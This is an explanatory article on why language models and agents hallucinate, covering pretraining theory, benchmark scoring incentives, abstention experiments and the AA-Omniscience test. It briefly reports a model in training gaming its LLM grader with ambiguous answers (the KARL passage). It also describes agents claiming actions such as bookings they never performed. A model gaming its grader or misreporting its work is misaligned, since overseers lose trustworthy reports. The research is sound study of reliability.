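# Hallucination, missing live information and the reliability of AI agents

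## What a language model knows, and how an agent looks things up

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. These models answer most everyday questions well, but they sometimes state false things fluently and confidently, which researchers call hallucination. On their own, they also have no information about anything that happened after their developer stopped collecting training text. To work around this, developers connect the model to other software, such as a search engine, a timetable or a shop's ordering system. An agent is a model that uses such software in a loop, choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again until it stops. Agents can look things up, which prevents many errors, but they can also spend money, delete files and send emails, and they sometimes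 do so based on false information.

### How facts get into the weights

Developers build a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model is trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). A training program feeds the model text from a huge collection, and the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. The program then computes a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. The penalty is close to zero when p is close to 1, and large when p is close to zero. The program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the penalty would be a little smaller next time, and repeats the process with more text.

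This procedure doesn't label sentences as true or false. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the model is trained only on examples of fluent language and has to approximate the overall pattern. Large models rarely make spelling mistakes because spelling follows rules that recur throughout the text. Rare, arbitrary facts follow no such rules, so a model can get one right reliably only if it appeared in the training text and influenced the model strongly enough during training.

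A language model does learn some facts, because knowing them makes the next word easier to predict. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, studied this in a small model trained on invented biographies. Each person had a name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. The researchers tested the model on sentences it had not seen, so it could not succeed by reciting memorised ones. The model first learned which cities and employers were common. Its performance then plateaued for a while at the level it could reach from those statistics alone, without knowing anything about any individual. During this plateau it was forming the internal circuits for recall, in which early layers combine the parts of a name, middle layers work roughly like a lookup table, and a late layer selects the attribute needed to complete the sentence. It learned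 the attributes of individual people only after the plateau.

As soon as the model began to answer correctly about people in its training data, it also began to give confident wrong answers about people who were not. It was generally less confident about the unfamiliar people, but still far too confident. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that such errors may accompany accurate recall in current models. Their model was tiny compared with commercial ones and did one artificial task, so the details may not apply to larger models.

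The second stage, post-training, turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers train it further on examples and graded attempts so that it follows instructions, answers in a useful form and can request a tool. This stage can also teach a model to abstain, meaning to answer "I don't know" or ask for more information, although common grading schemes score a lucky guess higher than abstaining.

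### Why the weights go out of date

Once training ends, a language model's weights stay fixed, even as it answers questions. If a user tells a chatbot about this morning's news, the chatbot can use it for the rest of that conversation, but not in another user's. Products with a "memory" feature save notes as text and paste them into later conversations, without changing the weights.

Adding each day's news to a model's weights is hard. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* that facts are spread across billions of numbers, which makes any single fact difficult to inspect, verify or update. They propose training models to look up many facts in an external database instead of memorising them. Zucchet and colleagues tried teaching their finished model about new people. Within the first few hundred training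 steps, its performance on the people it had already learned about collapsed, and it had learned very little about the new ones. Mixing old biographies back in helped it recover but didn't prevent the initial drop.

Each model has a training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*, a product page for an OpenAI model, lists a launch date of September 8, 2026 and a cutoff of April 30, more than four months earlier.

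A single date also describes the cutoff only roughly. Anthropic's *Models overview* distinguishes the end of the training data from an earlier date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it lists July 2025 as the end of the training data and January 2025 as the earlier date. The gap probably exists because people keep writing about an event for years, so the training data contains less about the last few months before the cutoff. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* gives a cutoff of March 2026 but warns that the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025 in some domains.

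### Context, tools and the missing clock

Besides its weights, a model can use its context, which is all the text it can read while answering, including instructions, the conversation so far and any documents. The context is temporary. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex sends the conversation history to the model again with every request, so the model rereads earlier messages rather than remembering them. The limit on the context's size is now generous, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives it as a little over a million tokens.

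Tool results are text that other software adds to the context when the model calls it. Live information usually reaches the model this way. For example, a timetable lookup can return a cancellation from five minutes ago, which the model could not have learned in training. But in the finished answer, a sentence based on the timetable looks the same as one that came from the model's weights. To tell them apart, someone has to open the trace, the full record of the agent's run, and check whether a tool returned the information.

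A language model has no clock. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) describes a model as something that "observes tokens, not elapsed time". The model can use the current date if the software puts it into the context or offers a tool that returns it. Otherwise, the model has to infer the year from its training data. Not every developer's standard prompt includes the date. Bolin's example of an environment message from Codex gives the working folder and the type of command line, but no date.

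A model can't tell how much time has passed during a task either. When Garikaparthi gave agents multi-step tasks and then asked how long they had taken, GPT-4o answered "30 seconds" for tasks that had run for ten minutes.

This matters for lookups because information that was fresh at the start of a conversation can be stale by the end. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, wrote conversations in which an agent looked something up and the user asked a further question some time later. The subjects ranged from archives, which hardly change, to stock prices, which change by the second. Human annotators judged whether the agent should look again or answer from what it had. Without timestamps, the models scored about 50% for agreement with the annotators, roughly the same as random guessing. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored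 above 65%. A model therefore needs to be given the time, but it may still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

### One question, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent, "Is the 9.40 train running today?" A falsehood can enter at each step that follows.

1. The software assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, today's date, a description of each available tool (here, one that looks up departures by station, date and time) and the user's question. Things can already go wrong here. The date may be missing, or the user may be mistaken about there being a 9.40 at all.

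2. The model writes a tool call, a short structured request that names the departures tool and fills in the station, date and time. But the user never named a station. If the user's home station is somewhere in the context, the model can use that, and if not, it should ask. If it fills in a likely station instead, every later step will concern the wrong train. The model may also skip the tool and answer from its weights, which hold an old timetable at best.

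3. The software runs the call. Anthropic's *How tool use works* is explicit that the model never runs anything on its own: it writes the request, and other software queries the database. That database may be out of date, or the call may fail. The errors that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists for web search include too many requests, an overlong query and an internal fault. After a failure the model can try again, report the problem or fill the gap with a guess.

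4. The software adds the result to the context and sends everything back to the model. Say the 9.40 is cancelled and the 9.45 is on time. The model may read the wrong line. Long runs carry a further risk, because when the history grows too long, an agent such as Codex replaces it with a shorter version. A detail that drops out at that point may be lost to every later step.

5. The model either writes another tool call, perhaps to book a seat on the 10.10, or writes a message to the user, which ends the loop. It produces this message in the same way as any other text. It can write "I've booked you on the 10.10" without having called the booking tool, and the basic loop contains no step that compares the sentence with what happened.

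In *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used real runs to derive a similar map of where errors arise: in planning, retrieval, reasoning, tool use or a mistaken message from the user. They trace a wrong final answer to the earliest step whose correction would have been enough to make it right. That step can come long before the end. In the train example, the last message might report the tool's result perfectly and still be wrong, because the model guessed the station in step 2.

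### What counts as a hallucination

OpenAI defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements that language models generate. A statement counts only if the model presents it as fact. This definition doesn't specify a cause, and researchers have used the word in conflicting ways. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries would call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who tests general knowledge would call it correct.

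One way to define hallucination is to first specify what the answer will be checked against. An evaluator has to choose a reference world (a document, the real world, the current state of a web page), and state which part of it the model could see and which source takes precedence when two conflict. A function T then labels each claim c in the answer to an input x as true, false or unknown, and the answer contains a hallucination if T(x, c) = false for at least one claim. Most discussions don't need this much formality, but it helps distinguish invented facts from similar errors.

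If a model with an April cutoff is asked in September who runs a company, it may give an outdated answer, naming the person who ran it in April. The model hasn't invented anything, because that answer was right in April. Adding a current document to the context will usually fix the error.

When a model misreads a document, it already has the right information. Liu, Gangal and colleagues describe an article about a company whose revenue missed analysts' expectations, and a summary in which the company beat them. They count this as hallucination too. Another search wouldn't help, but checking the summary against the article would.

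A lie, unlike a hallucination, requires the model to assert something that it otherwise treats as false. Anthropic (2026) tests for the two separately. In one test, the model answers factual questions on 41 subjects without being able to look anything up, and each answer is marked as right, wrong or declined. Another, called MASK, checks whether the model will say something it believes is false under pressure from a user or its instructions. Telling a lie from a hallucination usually requires comparing the false sentence with what the model says when nobody is pressing it, or reading its reasoning in the trace.

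Invented answers can have different causes. To tell them apart, Kim (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, proposes asking the same question in several wordings. If no wording produces the right answer, the model probably lacks the knowledge or can't reach it, and needs outside information or retraining. If some do, the model has the knowledge but applies it inconsistently, so a better prompt may be enough. Kim leaves out answers in which the model expresses uncertainty, since the reader then has at least some warning.

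### When the model acts

An agent can hallucinate in its actions as well as in its text. In another example from Liu, Gangal and colleagues, an agent has instructions to press "Submit" on a payment form. The form has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel" buttons, and the agent tries to click a Submit button that doesn't exist. The click does nothing, so this error is harmless, but hallucinated actions often take effect.

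When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, a person usually reads it before anything happens. A traveller who is wrongly told that the 9.40 train is cancelled may check the station board. An agent that makes the same mistake and has access to the traveller's account can refund the ticket and buy another within seconds, before the traveller notices. The damage a falsehood can do therefore depends heavily on the agent's tools. An agent that can only read a timetable can misinform the traveller, but one that can also use a payment card can waste their money too.

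An agent is more likely to make an error in a longer run. If every step has a 99% chance of being right, and the steps are independent, then a run of 20 steps is free of errors about 82% of the time and a run of 100 steps about 37%. Real steps aren't independent. An early mistake stays in the context, where later steps may build on it, but a tool result can also expose a mistake. If the model searches for a train that doesn't exist, the search returns nothing, and the model gets a chance to correct itself that it wouldn't have had in a single answer. A tool result can only expose a mistake that affects the result, so an email program that reports "sent" doesn't show whether the email is true.

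## Why models invent facts: the missing birthday

In 2025, researchers at OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of their colleague Adam Tauman Kalai. It gave three different dates, all wrong. OpenAI reports that the chatbot also gave three wrong titles for his PhD dissertation.

Kalai is the lead author of a mathematical account of why this happens, published as a preprint in September 2025 and in *Nature* in April 2026. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) start with a similar failure in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. On 11 November 2025 they asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". PGGB is the Production Guild of Great Britain. A person who didn't know that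 would probably have said so, or asked where the letters came from.

They argue that pretraining gives a model a tendency to make up facts it hasn't learned, even if every sentence in the training text is true. Later training could remove that tendency, they say, but developers mostly compare models on tests where guessing scores better than answering "I don't know".

### Judging a sentence and writing one

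Kalai and colleagues compare writing true sentences with the easier task of deciding whether a given sentence is true, which they call the "is it valid?" problem. A classifier receives a mix of texts, half valid examples from the training data and half randomly chosen errors, and labels each as valid or not. Its accuracy depends on the subject. It can learn to reject the misspelling "Greatings", but no rule distinguishes a person's real birthday from the 364 other dates, so a classifier that has never seen the birthday can only guess.

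Any language model can act as such a classifier, because it gives a probability to every text. The rule is to label a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off. Theorem 1 links the model's performance at the two tasks:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The symbols have these meanings:

- V is the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible but erroneous ones. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each, and the cut-off is 1/|E|.
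- err is the probability that a text written by the model belongs to E.
- err_iiv is the share of the half-and-half mix that the model labels wrongly when it acts as a classifier ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- δ measures miscalibration. Let T be the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above the cut-off. Then δ = |q(T) − p(T)|, where q(T) is the total probability the model gives to those texts and p(T) is the share of the training distribution that they make up.

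If |V|/|E| and δ are small, a model makes false statements at least about twice as often as it mislabels them.

The smallest possible case has one person and 365 texts, each giving a different birthday. The right one was not in the model's training data, so the model gives every date probability 1/365. That is just under the cut-off of 1/364, so when the model is used as a classifier, it rejects every date, including the right one. The right date makes up half of the mix, so err_iiv is 0.5. No text is above the cut-off, so T is empty and δ is zero. The theorem then gives err ≥ 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 0.9973. The model's actual error rate, 364/365, is also about 0.9973.

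The factor of two comes from the way the mix is built. Each erroneous text makes up 1/(2|E|) of it. If the model puts that text above the cut-off, it writes the text with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is more than twice the text's share of the mix. Valid texts below the cut-off need a different argument. A calibrated model writes texts from below the cut-off about as often as they occur in the training distribution. Few of these can be valid, because there are at most |V| valid texts and the model writes each with a probability of no more than 1/|E|, so the rest must be errors.

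The theorem is only useful if δ is small, which there is good reason to expect after pretraining. Suppose 70% of training texts fall in T, but the model gives T a total probability of 60%. Scaling up all the probabilities in T would reduce the −log p penalty that pretraining minimises, so training should close the gap. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the average penalty under this kind of rescaling, and the slope is zero at a minimum.

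A model can avoid errors by being badly calibrated. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, gives the example of a model that answers "I don't know" to everything and so never states a falsehood. Suppose 10% of the training texts are "I don't know". As a classifier, this model accepts only that text and rejects all other valid ones, so err_iiv is 0.45, which doubles to 0.9. But δ is also 0.9, because the model gives "I don't know" a probability of 1 instead of 0.1. The two cancel, so the theorem allows an error rate of zero.

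Theorem 1 applies most strongly to a model that has only been pretrained, which imitates its training text and is therefore roughly calibrated. It doesn't prove that every language model must hallucinate. Adding more examples of "I don't know" to the training text wouldn't solve the problem. A model that said "I don't know" every time it lacked a fact would usually say it more often than it appears in the text, so pretraining would push the model back towards guessing. Post-training can deliberately break the calibration, and Kalai and colleagues say that a post-trained model should be poorly calibrated in this sense.

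### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a pretrained model will get arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, wrong. They base the estimate on the singleton rate, the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the data. They conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

The argument uses the people whose birthdays appear only once in the data to estimate how many people are missing from it. It doesn't depend on the model forgetting the birthdays it saw once. The

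 method goes back to Alan Turing, who used it to estimate how much of a population a sample has missed. If one in five notes in a long series of biographical notes concerns a person who has come up only once, then roughly one in five of the next notes will probably concern someone who hasn't come up at all. A calibrated model will give dates for those missing people too, and nearly all the dates will be wrong.

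The full statement, Theorem 3, has some corrections:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The inequality holds with at least 99% probability. The rounded version understates the effect of the term with N. If δ is zero and there are a billion examples, that term is about 0.005, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least about 19%. With a million examples, the term is about 0.12 and the minimum falls to about 8%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated algorithm has an error rate barely above the singleton rate when N is large, so no one could raise the lower bound by much.

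The theorem assumes that:

- each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, with only one way to write it;
- the training data contains no errors;
- users ask questions in the same proportions as the training data.

None of these assumptions holds in practice. Kalai and colleagues expect most of the violations to make hallucination worse, because training text contains mistakes and users ask about things the text rarely covers. They cite experiments by Miao and Kearns, published in 2026, as largely confirming the link between hallucination, singletons and calibration.

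The bound is uninformative when the singleton rate is near zero. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, and the training data mentions nearly every capital many times. But models are also notorious for inventing references to books and articles, even though real ones usually appear in several places because authors and publishers publicise them. Kalai and colleagues attribute these errors instead to models that represent their subject badly. A neural network stores titles less reliably than a database filled from the same training text would.

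The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the previous two, made this kind of error. Such a model can't correctly complete both "She lost it and was completely out of…" and "He lost it and was completely out of…", because its only input in both cases is "out of", which fits "her mind" and "his mind" equally well. If the two sentences are equally common, it gets at least half of them wrong, however much text it was trained on. Modern models have a similar weakness in counting letters, because they process text as tokens rather than letters.

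### Why a guess scores better

Post-training reduces hallucination considerably. Kalai and colleagues attribute what remains partly to how developers score models. Most benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) report accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly, so "I don't know" and a wrong answer both score zero. A model that guesses "September 10" for an unknown birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point. On a test graded this way, some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

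Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and the credit is small. On WildBench's ten-point scale, a response that doesn't help the user scores 3 or 4, while a fair response containing hallucinations can score 5 or 6.

Developers use such scores to choose which version of a model to release, and some use the same kind of grading as a reward during training. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives the example of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where a response earns a reward only if it contains the right number. It also qualifies the argument about guessing. Even a blind guess has a fair chance of a point on a multiple-choice test, but when the model has to write a program or a number, guessing helps only if it has some idea of the answer.

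Results on SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, show how much an accuracy score can leave out. One question asks in what years the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini, first without mentioning any scoring rule, and then after telling them that only right answers counted and that they should always make their best guess.

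| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, no rule stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

With no rule stated, o4-mini is almost five points more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. An earlier run by OpenAI showed the same pattern: o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong. When the stated rule favors guessing, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate. Guessing raised its share of right answers by 5.8 points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9 points, so it had evidently been declining mostly questions it couldn't answer.

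### Putting a price on errors

A test can discourage guessing by taking points off for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. A guess with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). If the examiner wants models to answer only above a confidence threshold t, the penalty should be L = t/(1 − t).

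At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A guess that is 60% likely to be right scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model should abstain. One that is 80% likely to be right scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so it should answer. The examiner can set the same incentive without negative marks by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.75 for an abstention.

School examiners have long used penalties like this. Kalai and colleagues add two proposals. The first is to state the scoring rule in the question, which they call an "open rubric". A model can then adjust its answers to the rule, as students do when they know how an exam is marked. The penalty can also vary between questions, since a made-up weight limit for a lift does more harm than a made-up acronym. Horokh and Rizzo mention a "net score" that Anthropic used in 2026, which subtracts wrong answers from right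 ones and so fixes the threshold for answering at 50% on every question. The second proposal is to apply these rules to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a separate hallucination test has little influence when dozens of other tests reward guessing.

### The experiment with stated rules

To test the incentives, Kalai and colleagues ran all 4,326 SimpleQA questions in February 2026 on four leading models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They used thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, which correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. They also tried a consistency check as a simple remedy. The model answers each question twice, then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, the software returns the first answer, and otherwise it returns "I don't know". This check would have caught the chatbot that gave three birthdays for Kalai, but not a model that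 repeats the same mistake.

Each pair of numbers in the results below gives the average score without the check and then with it. "Net score" is the score with a penalty of 1.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Net score, no rule stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Net score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
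| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check cut Gemini 3 Pro's error rate from about 28% to 9% and GPT-5's from about 44% to 14%. Subtracting the net scores from the accuracies in the first two columns gives these error rates. But accuracy also fell for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check. When the rule was stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty.

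The improvement in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because abstaining makes no sense without a penalty, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead, which unsurprisingly helps a little. With a penalty of 1, the check improved the scores whether or not the models knew the rule. Caution is rewarded mainly because of the penalty. Stating the rule allows one model to do well both when it should guess and when it shouldn't. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, raised its accuracy from 0.37 to 0.46 when told to guess.

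At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the check had negative scores, so they would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question. Kalai and colleagues report that abstention rose with the threshold in all cases but one. It didn't rise enough, because the models were wrong far more often than the thresholds allowed.

The researchers used default settings without tuning, so the table isn't a fair ranking of the models. They also acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) accounts for this by describing a test of commercial products that answer from retrieved documents, without giving them the scoring rule. It applies a penalty of 4, or a threshold of 0.8, only after the products have answered. The test measures how cautious a product is for ordinary customers, but not whether it would adjust if a customer explained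 the stakes.

### Do models follow a stated threshold?

The evidence that most challenges open rubrics comes from Moon's *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026). Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion weights each, using the wording Kalai and colleagues had proposed. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added one line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", abstention rose to 91%.

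With the extra line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 had almost no effect, lowering abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, abstention fell by 5.5 points, although a model that followed the rule would have abstained at least as often. Some models declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a stricter one. In the worst case, Moon found that decisions on 40% of the questions didn't fit any consistent use of the thresholds.

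Moon tested whether the models' problem was not knowing how likely they were to be right. The prompt showed a model its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the average was 0.037. At least some of these models, then, seem to have trouble applying the rule even when they are given the probability.

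Moon also had software, rather than the model, decide whether to give an answer. The software asked the model whether its answer was true, used questions with known answers to convert the reply into a probability, and withheld the answer if the probability was below a threshold. Raising the threshold can never make this system answer more questions. It answered 46% of questions at 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. At 0.5 it clearly beat the models' own decisions. But when Moon set it up with one collection of trivia questions and applied it to another with more obscure subjects, it did worse at 0.75 than abstaining on every question. To use this method, a developer would need questions with known answers that are much like the ones users will ask.

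Moon found similar results in eight other open models with up to 32 billion weights, none of them frontier models. The four large models in the *Nature* experiment did abstain more as the threshold rose. Moon mentions earlier work in which large models also responded to stated thresholds, but imprecisely. GPT-4o, for instance, abstained on 47% of questions when told to answer anything it was at least 10% sure of. *I-CALM* (2026) tried to make existing models more careful by stating payoffs. Its main finding, as Moon reports it, was that offering a reward for abstaining had much more effect than raising the penalty for errors. Stated rules can therefore make a model more cautious, but a high abstention rate doesn't show that the model is weighing the stakes.

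Training is another way to change the incentives. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), researchers rewarded the small model Qwen3-8B for responses that retrieved documents didn't contradict. Afterwards it abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test about both well-known and obscure people and things. When it answered, it was right 40.2% of the time, up from 22.3%, though it gave somewhat fewer right answers in total. On GPQA, a hard science test, it abstained on 27.5% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 49.4% to 60.9%.

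Models can also learn to exploit a penalty. *KARL* (2026) used another language model to grade each response as correct, incorrect or an abstention. The model in training began to write ambiguous responses, which the grader could read as correct if they included the right answer and as abstentions if they didn't. *KARL* fixed this by identifying abstentions with a plain text search for phrases such as "I don't know" and sending only the remaining responses to the grader.

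Moon's attempt at training had a different weakness. A version of the open model OLMo 3 learned to abstain at two stated thresholds. At 0.75, a threshold it hadn't seen in training, it answered only 1% of questions, but it answered more than 93% when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words".

### A familiar name

Kalai and colleagues treat the model as a set of probabilities and don't look at how it arrives at them. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) partly explains what happens inside one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, when it declines to answer. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how some features strengthen or suppress others.

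The researchers tested a model with an unknown name, Michael Batkin. When they gave it the start of a sentence about the sport Batkin plays, outside the usual chat format, it completed the sentence with "Pickleball". The theory of pretraining predicts this, since such a sentence nearly always continues with a sport. In a chat, the same model said it had no record of such a person. The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default in a chat. When the question is about someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers.

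The researchers could cause hallucinations by interfering with this mechanism. When they switched on the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, the model fairly consistently generated the claim that Batkin plays chess.

The same thing can happen without interference if the model recognises a name but knows little else about the person. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Kalai's birthday may be a similar case, since a model could easily have seen the name on many papers without ever seeing the date.

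This account helps explain why post-training doesn't remove all invented facts. Whether the model answers depends partly on whether the subject is familiar, and a familiar subject can still have unfamiliar details. *Do I Know This Entity?* supports the idea, using related methods to find internal signals for whether a model recognises an entity. Changing those signals could make a model refuse questions about known entities or invent details about unknown ones.

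The evidence is still limited. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that a person needs several hours to understand the result. Some interventions also failed. Activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan, so the mechanism probably has parts the researchers didn't find.

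### Is hallucination inevitable?

Several papers claim to prove that no language model can be free of hallucinations. The best known is *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024). It defines a simplified world in which a function gives the true output for every input, and counts any model output that differs from the function's as a hallucination. It uses results from learning theory to show that no model can learn every computable function, so a model that people use as a general problem solver will sometimes be wrong.

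As *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, the core of the argument is diagonalisation, a technique from the theory of computation. We can make numbered lists of all possible models and all possible questions, then choose the truth so that the right answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model is then wrong about at least one question. Better training or a cleverer design doesn't help, because the improved model is also on the list of models.

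This argument is valid, but it has little bearing on invented birthdays. It relies on a ground truth chosen so that each model gets something wrong, and it doesn't give an error rate. A model could be wrong on one question in a trillion and still satisfy the theorem. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the formal result and argues that the errors can be made too rare to matter.

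OpenAI argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. It adds that a model can sometimes recognise its limits more easily than it can answer correctly. For example, a small model with no Māori can say so when it gets a question in that language, but one with some Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

Much of this dispute is about definitions. If any mismatch with the truth is a hallucination, then "I don't know" is one too whenever a true answer exists. OpenAI's definition requires a false statement, so a model can avoid all hallucinations by never answering. *Calibrated language models must hallucinate*, an earlier paper by Kalai and the computer scientist Santosh Vempala, is compatible with OpenAI's position despite its title, because a model that abstains often enough is no longer calibrated in the theorem's sense.

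OpenAI is right that a model isn't mathematically forced to state falsehoods, because it can abstain. But a model that always abstains is useless, so the practical problem is to abstain on the right questions. Without the consistency check, none of the four large models in the *Nature* experiment did this well enough to earn a positive score at the higher penalties. Search can supply many missing facts, but a model would still need to abstain when no answer is available, such as when it is asked for the birthday of a person who has never made it public.

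### From answers to actions

The theory of Kalai and colleagues deals with single answers, which are right, wrong or abstentions. An agent can also look something up before it answers. Suppose an agent is 60% sure which station a traveller means, and the threshold is 0.75, so a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 3. A guess scores −0.6 on average and an abstention scores 0. If the agent can check the traveller's previous bookings and become 95% sure, answering after the check scores 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = +0.8 on average, minus any penalty for checking. The scoring rule can accommodate such checks, but the experiments on SimpleQA didn't test whether models would choose to make them.

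When an agent takes a series of actions, the penalty for an error also changes from step to step. Wrongly concluding that a train is cancelled does far more harm when the agent refunds the ticket than when it is comparing timetables. An examiner can print one value of L beside a question, but an agent would have to estimate the harm of an error before each step.

Theorem 3 also assumes that questions come from the same fixed distribution as the training data. But an agent partly creates its own questions, because if it guesses the wrong station, that guess determines what it looks up next.

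The singleton rate doesn't cover an agent's false statements about its own work. The agent's trace, rather than its training data, records whether it has run a test or booked a seat. The argument about incentives may still apply, because benchmarks for agents often use all-or-nothing grading too. Kalai and colleagues point to SWE-bench, where models try to fix real software problems. A model that submits a broken fix gets the same score as one that says it couldn't find a solution.

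## How often current models answer when they do not know: the AA-Omniscience test

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test that takes off a point for every wrong answer, much as Kalai and colleagues recommend. The first version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions that models had to answer from their weights, without search or documents.

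### Where the questions come from

The questions cover 42 topics in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose fields where people increasingly use language models and the work depends on exact facts. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation and other authoritative sources, then rewrote or dropped the bad ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has several possible answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation last changed because that tests knowledge of a web page rather than of Python.

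The researchers wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and they tried each one on models from many laboratories to keep the set difficult. One question asks for the higher heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place; the answer is 24.8. Fewer than 2% of the questions first became answerable in 2025, so an early training cutoff has little effect on a model's score.

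According to the prompt, the model should give just the answer, but admitting that it doesn't know, or that it needs more context or tools, is better than getting the answer wrong. The prompt doesn't include the size of the penalty for a wrong answer. A second model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For the coal coke question, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain of the value counts as not attempted.

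### Calculating the hallucination rate

Let c be the number of correct answers, p the partially correct ones, i the incorrect ones and a the abstentions. Jackson and colleagues report three figures:

- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

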